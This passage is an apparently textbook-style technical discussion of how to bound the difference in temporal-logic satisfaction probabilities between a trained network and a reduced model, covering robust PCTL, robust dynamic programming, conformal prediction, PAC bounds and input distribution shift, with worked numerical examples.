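The bound for k steps counts all k steps, even those after the run has satisfied or violated the property. A better bound counts only the steps until then. Suppose the states from which a run cannot reach the goal have their own label, and let N be the number of steps until a run reaches the goal or one of these states. Spork and colleagues report that the two systems' probabilities of eventually reaching the goal differ by at most δ times the expected value of N, and show that this bound is tight. With δ = 0.001 and an expected ten steps, the probabilities differ by at most 0.01, so they might be 0.5 and 0.49.

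The extra label also resolves the paradox of the leak. The first chain can never become unsafe but the second can, so their safe states now have different labels and are no longer related.

### Probability thresholds in formulas

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts probability thresholds into formulas, as in "with probability at least 0.9, the output stays in range for 100 steps". In *Robust PCTL Model Checking*, D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen (2012) strengthen and relax such formulas by moving these thresholds. With δ = 0.0001, the error over 100 steps is at most 0.01, so the strengthened formula requires a probability of at least 0.91 and the relaxed one at least 0.89.

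A formula is called robust if, for every part of it, each state either satisfies the strengthened version of that part or violates the relaxed version. Related states then agree on the formula. The condition has to hold at every state of the chain, because small differences can add up along a series of related states. Suppose eleven states move to a goal with probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With δ = 0.1, each state is related to its neighbours, but the first never moves to the goal and the last always does. The formula "the next state is the goal with probability at least 0.5" is not robust here, because the state with probability 0.5 satisfies the relaxed version but not the strengthened one.

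D'Innocenzo and colleagues illustrate this with the dice game craps. The probability of losing on the next roll is 1/9 at the start and 1/6 in every later round. Rounding all transition probabilities to three decimals gives a precision of 0.002. The property "the player loses on the next roll with probability at most 0.15" is robust at that precision, because 0.15 is far enough from both values. Rounding to one decimal gives a precision of 0.2, which is too coarse for this threshold.

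For "until", the threshold must shift by the error accumulated up to the deadline. The printed theorem uses the error for the original chain, but the proof needs the error for a modified chain in which each run stops once the formula is known to be true or false on that run. The error for the modified chain can be much larger. Suppose state s moves to "good" and to "bad" with probability 0.001 each, a related state t moves to them with probabilities 0.0015 and 0.0005, and both states otherwise stay where they are. After "good" or "bad", the run restarts from s. At any single step, the probabilities of being in "good" differ by at most 0.0005, but the probability of reaching "good" before "bad" is 0.5 from s and 0.75 from t.

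Spork and colleagues also report an earlier result for PCTL formulas without unbounded "until". If every "until" in the formula has the same deadline k and the states match with error δ for n steps, the error in the probabilities depends linearly on n, δ and k. For chains that can move at any moment, *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) adds a second tolerance, which limits how much the logarithms of related states' exit rates can differ.

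### Errors in both output and probability

A reduced model of a random network usually has slightly wrong outputs and probabilities. Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, use a relation that bounds the two errors separately. The outputs of related states differ by at most ε, and a joint draw of their next states gives related states again with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ = 0, this is an approximate simulation in which the outputs stay within ε throughout a run with probability one. The relation is meant for controller design and lets the original system respond with a different input, but one can add the requirement of equal inputs, which a comparison with a trained network needs.

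The transfer theorem also applies directly to random behaviour. With probability at least (1 − δ)^N, the joint runs stay related for N steps, with outputs within ε of each other. So if, with probability p, the reduced model satisfies a formula with horizon N by a margin above Lε, the network satisfies it with probability at least p − (1 − (1 − δ)^N). For example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001, if the reduced model stays below 1.15 for 100 steps with probability 0.97, the network stays below 1.2 for those steps with probability at least 0.96.

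Accepting a larger value of ε or δ can often make the other smaller. In Haesaert and Soudjani's construction for linear systems, the bound ε has to hold only for noise values in a set of probability at least 1 − δ. Excluding more of the rare, large values from this set raises δ but can lower ε.

For a goal without a deadline, the N-step bound becomes useless as N grows. A longer horizon gives the reduced model more time to reach the goal but also increases the error, so the guaranteed probability first rises and then falls to zero. Haesaert and Soudjani avoid this for co-safe formulas, whose satisfaction always shows in a finite part of the run (Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate, 2017, *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement*). These formulas can use "eventually" and "until", but not "always" without a time limit.

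They translate the formula into a finite automaton that reads the outputs and enters an accepting state once the run has established the property. Let V(x, q) be the guaranteed probability of acceptance from state x of the reduced model and state q of the automaton. Starting from V = 0, they repeat three operations:

1. For each possible next state x′, find the automaton states that some output within ε of the reduced model's could lead to, and take the worst of their values. An accepting state counts as 1.
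2. Average these values over x′.
3. Subtract δ, and replace a negative result by 0.

The values rise to a limit, which is a lower bound on the network's probability of satisfying the formula. The method subtracts δ only while the property is undecided, so the subtraction lowers the bound by at most δ times the mean number of steps until acceptance. For runs that can never reach acceptance, the count stops when they enter a set of states they cannot leave.

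Suppose the reduced model reaches its goal with probability 0.1 at each step, ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. The limit satisfies V = 0.1 + 0.9V − 0.001, so V = 0.99. The loss of 0.01 is the mean waiting time of ten steps multiplied by δ. The bound for N steps is weaker, with a best value of about 0.947 at N = 45. If the probability of reaching the goal were only 0.001 per step, the limit would be 0, because δ could account for the whole chance of success.

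Haesaert and Soudjani also compute upper bounds by taking the best automaton state and adding δ. Subtracting the upper bound for "eventually unsafe" from 1 gives a lower bound for "always safe". In the leak example, the upper bound computed from the chain that never leaves grows by 0.001 per step and reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, so the lower bound for "always safe" is 0, which is the correct value for the chain that leaks.

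One of their examples reduces a three-dimensional linear system to one dimension, with ε = 1.2266 and δ = 0.03. The output must eventually enter the range from −2 to 2 and remain there for three more steps. To guarantee this, the reduced model's output has to stay within about 0.77 of zero, and each step of waiting can lower the guaranteed probability by up to three percentage points.

### Error bounds estimated from samples

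If both systems are deterministic but nobody can prove a useful ε, one can measure it instead. One draws n input sequences from the distribution that the network will receive in use, runs both systems on each, and records the largest output difference over each run. For an allowed failure rate α, conformal prediction uses the k-th smallest difference as the bound ε̂, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* that such a threshold covers a new case with probability at least 1 − α if the new case and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new difference is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1.

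With 99 runs and α = 0.05, ε̂ is the 95th smallest difference. A failure rate of 0.001 requires at least 999 runs. The difference recorded for each run needs to be the maximum over its steps, because separate 95% bounds for 50 steps could each fail on different runs and leave no guarantee for the run as a whole.

If verification shows that every run of the reduced model has a margin above Lε̂, the network satisfies the formula on a new random run with probability at least 1 − α. If only some runs have such a margin, the probability that a run passes the margin test and the network still violates the formula is at most α, but the violation rate among runs that pass can be higher. For example, if 10% of runs pass and α is 5%, the network could violate the formula on up to half of the runs that pass.

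The conformal probability also averages over the recorded runs. With 99 independent runs and α = 0.05, the share of future runs that a given ε̂ covers has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so an ε̂ computed from an unlucky sample may cover only 91%. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound treats the randomness of the sample separately from that of future runs. With confidence 1 − β over the choice of sample, it covers at least a stated share of future runs.

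Suppose we fix ε̂ in advance and find no larger difference in 1,500 independent test runs. Then, with confidence 1 − β for β = 10⁻⁹, at most 1.4% of future runs will exceed ε̂. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 21 million runs, with none exceeding ε̂.

### Margins with a PAC guarantee

In *pacSTL*, Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) combine PAC bounds with STL margins. They start from a tube, a sequence of sets that contains a whole future run with the stated probability and confidence. For each predicate and each step, they compute the smallest and largest value of h over the set, then combine these intervals using the usual minima and maxima to get an interval for the formula's margin. The formula holds if this interval lies above zero and fails if it lies below zero. Otherwise the verdict is undefined. One could build such a tube from a reduced model's trace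 and ε̂.

They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables. The quadrotor had to stay below 1.5 metres, remain above 0.85 metres after the first second, and avoid moving and rotating fast at the same time. They built the tube from 1,500 runs and tested it on another 1,500, with β = 10⁻⁹. For comparison, they estimated an interval directly from the margins of sampled runs.

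| | margin interval | share of runs that may fall outside | time |
|---|---|---|---|
| tube | 0.035 to 0.131 | 9.1% | 0.4 s |
| direct estimate | 0.063 to 0.120 | 2.2% | 6.6 s |

Both intervals are positive, so at least 90.9% of runs satisfy the specification by the tube method and at least 97.8% by the direct estimate. The tube gives a weaker guarantee but can be reused for other formulas, whereas the direct estimate must be recalculated for each one. The reported time for the tube covers only the evaluation of the formula, while 6.1 of the 6.6 seconds went into generating samples. The tube is also conservative, since every margin in 150,000 further runs fell inside its interval.

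In a second test, a ship had to recognise a possible head-on collision, and each evaluation took 82 milliseconds on average. When the verdict is undefined, the ship can turn away at once because the danger condition might hold, or wait until the whole interval is positive.

*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) builds a finite model of an unknown random system from data. It bounds the error in the satisfaction probability, and the bound holds only with a stated confidence. One part of the bound comes from dividing the state space into cells, and the other comes from the limited data. Both parts grow linearly with the number of steps, so the paper recommends the bound for properties with a time limit.

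### When the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If ε̂ is estimated for the three-bit memory with pulses at least 30 steps apart, and pulses later arrive every five steps, the network may spend much more time near its saddles and the guarantee no longer applies. It also doesn't apply to inputs found by searching for disagreement between the two systems, because those inputs are not random draws. A proved ε still holds in both cases if its proof covers those inputs.

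If the change in the input distribution is known, Wang and colleagues weight each recorded run by its input's density in use divided by that input's density in the sample, then take the quantile of the weighted values. This requires the relation between input and result to stay the same, which it does for two fixed deterministic systems because the input alone determines the output difference. It also requires that the sample could have contained every kind of input that occurs in use.

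The guarantee is exact only for the true weights. Wang and colleagues estimate the weights from the distances between neighbouring data points and cap them. They also use the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², to measure how much usable data remains, which is little when the weights are very unequal. If five of 100 runs have weight 10 and the other 95 have weight 0.1, the effective sample size is about 7.

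Wang and colleagues tested the method on formulas that classify recorded runs, not on errors of reduced models. Weighted and ordinary conformal prediction gave almost the same results. They suggest that retraining the formulas on data from the new distribution had already removed most of the mismatch, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the weights work when the mismatch is large.

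If one knows only that the change is small, one can enlarge ε̂ instead. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) does this for a controller's predicted path. It widens the prediction set to account for every distribution within a chosen distance of the original, computes the smallest margin over the set, and switches to a safe action if that margin is negative. For example, if no event's probability can change by more than 0.03, a bound that covers 98% of the original runs still covers at least 95% of the new ones. The 0.03 limit is an assumption about future inputs that one cannot confirm from the recorded runs.
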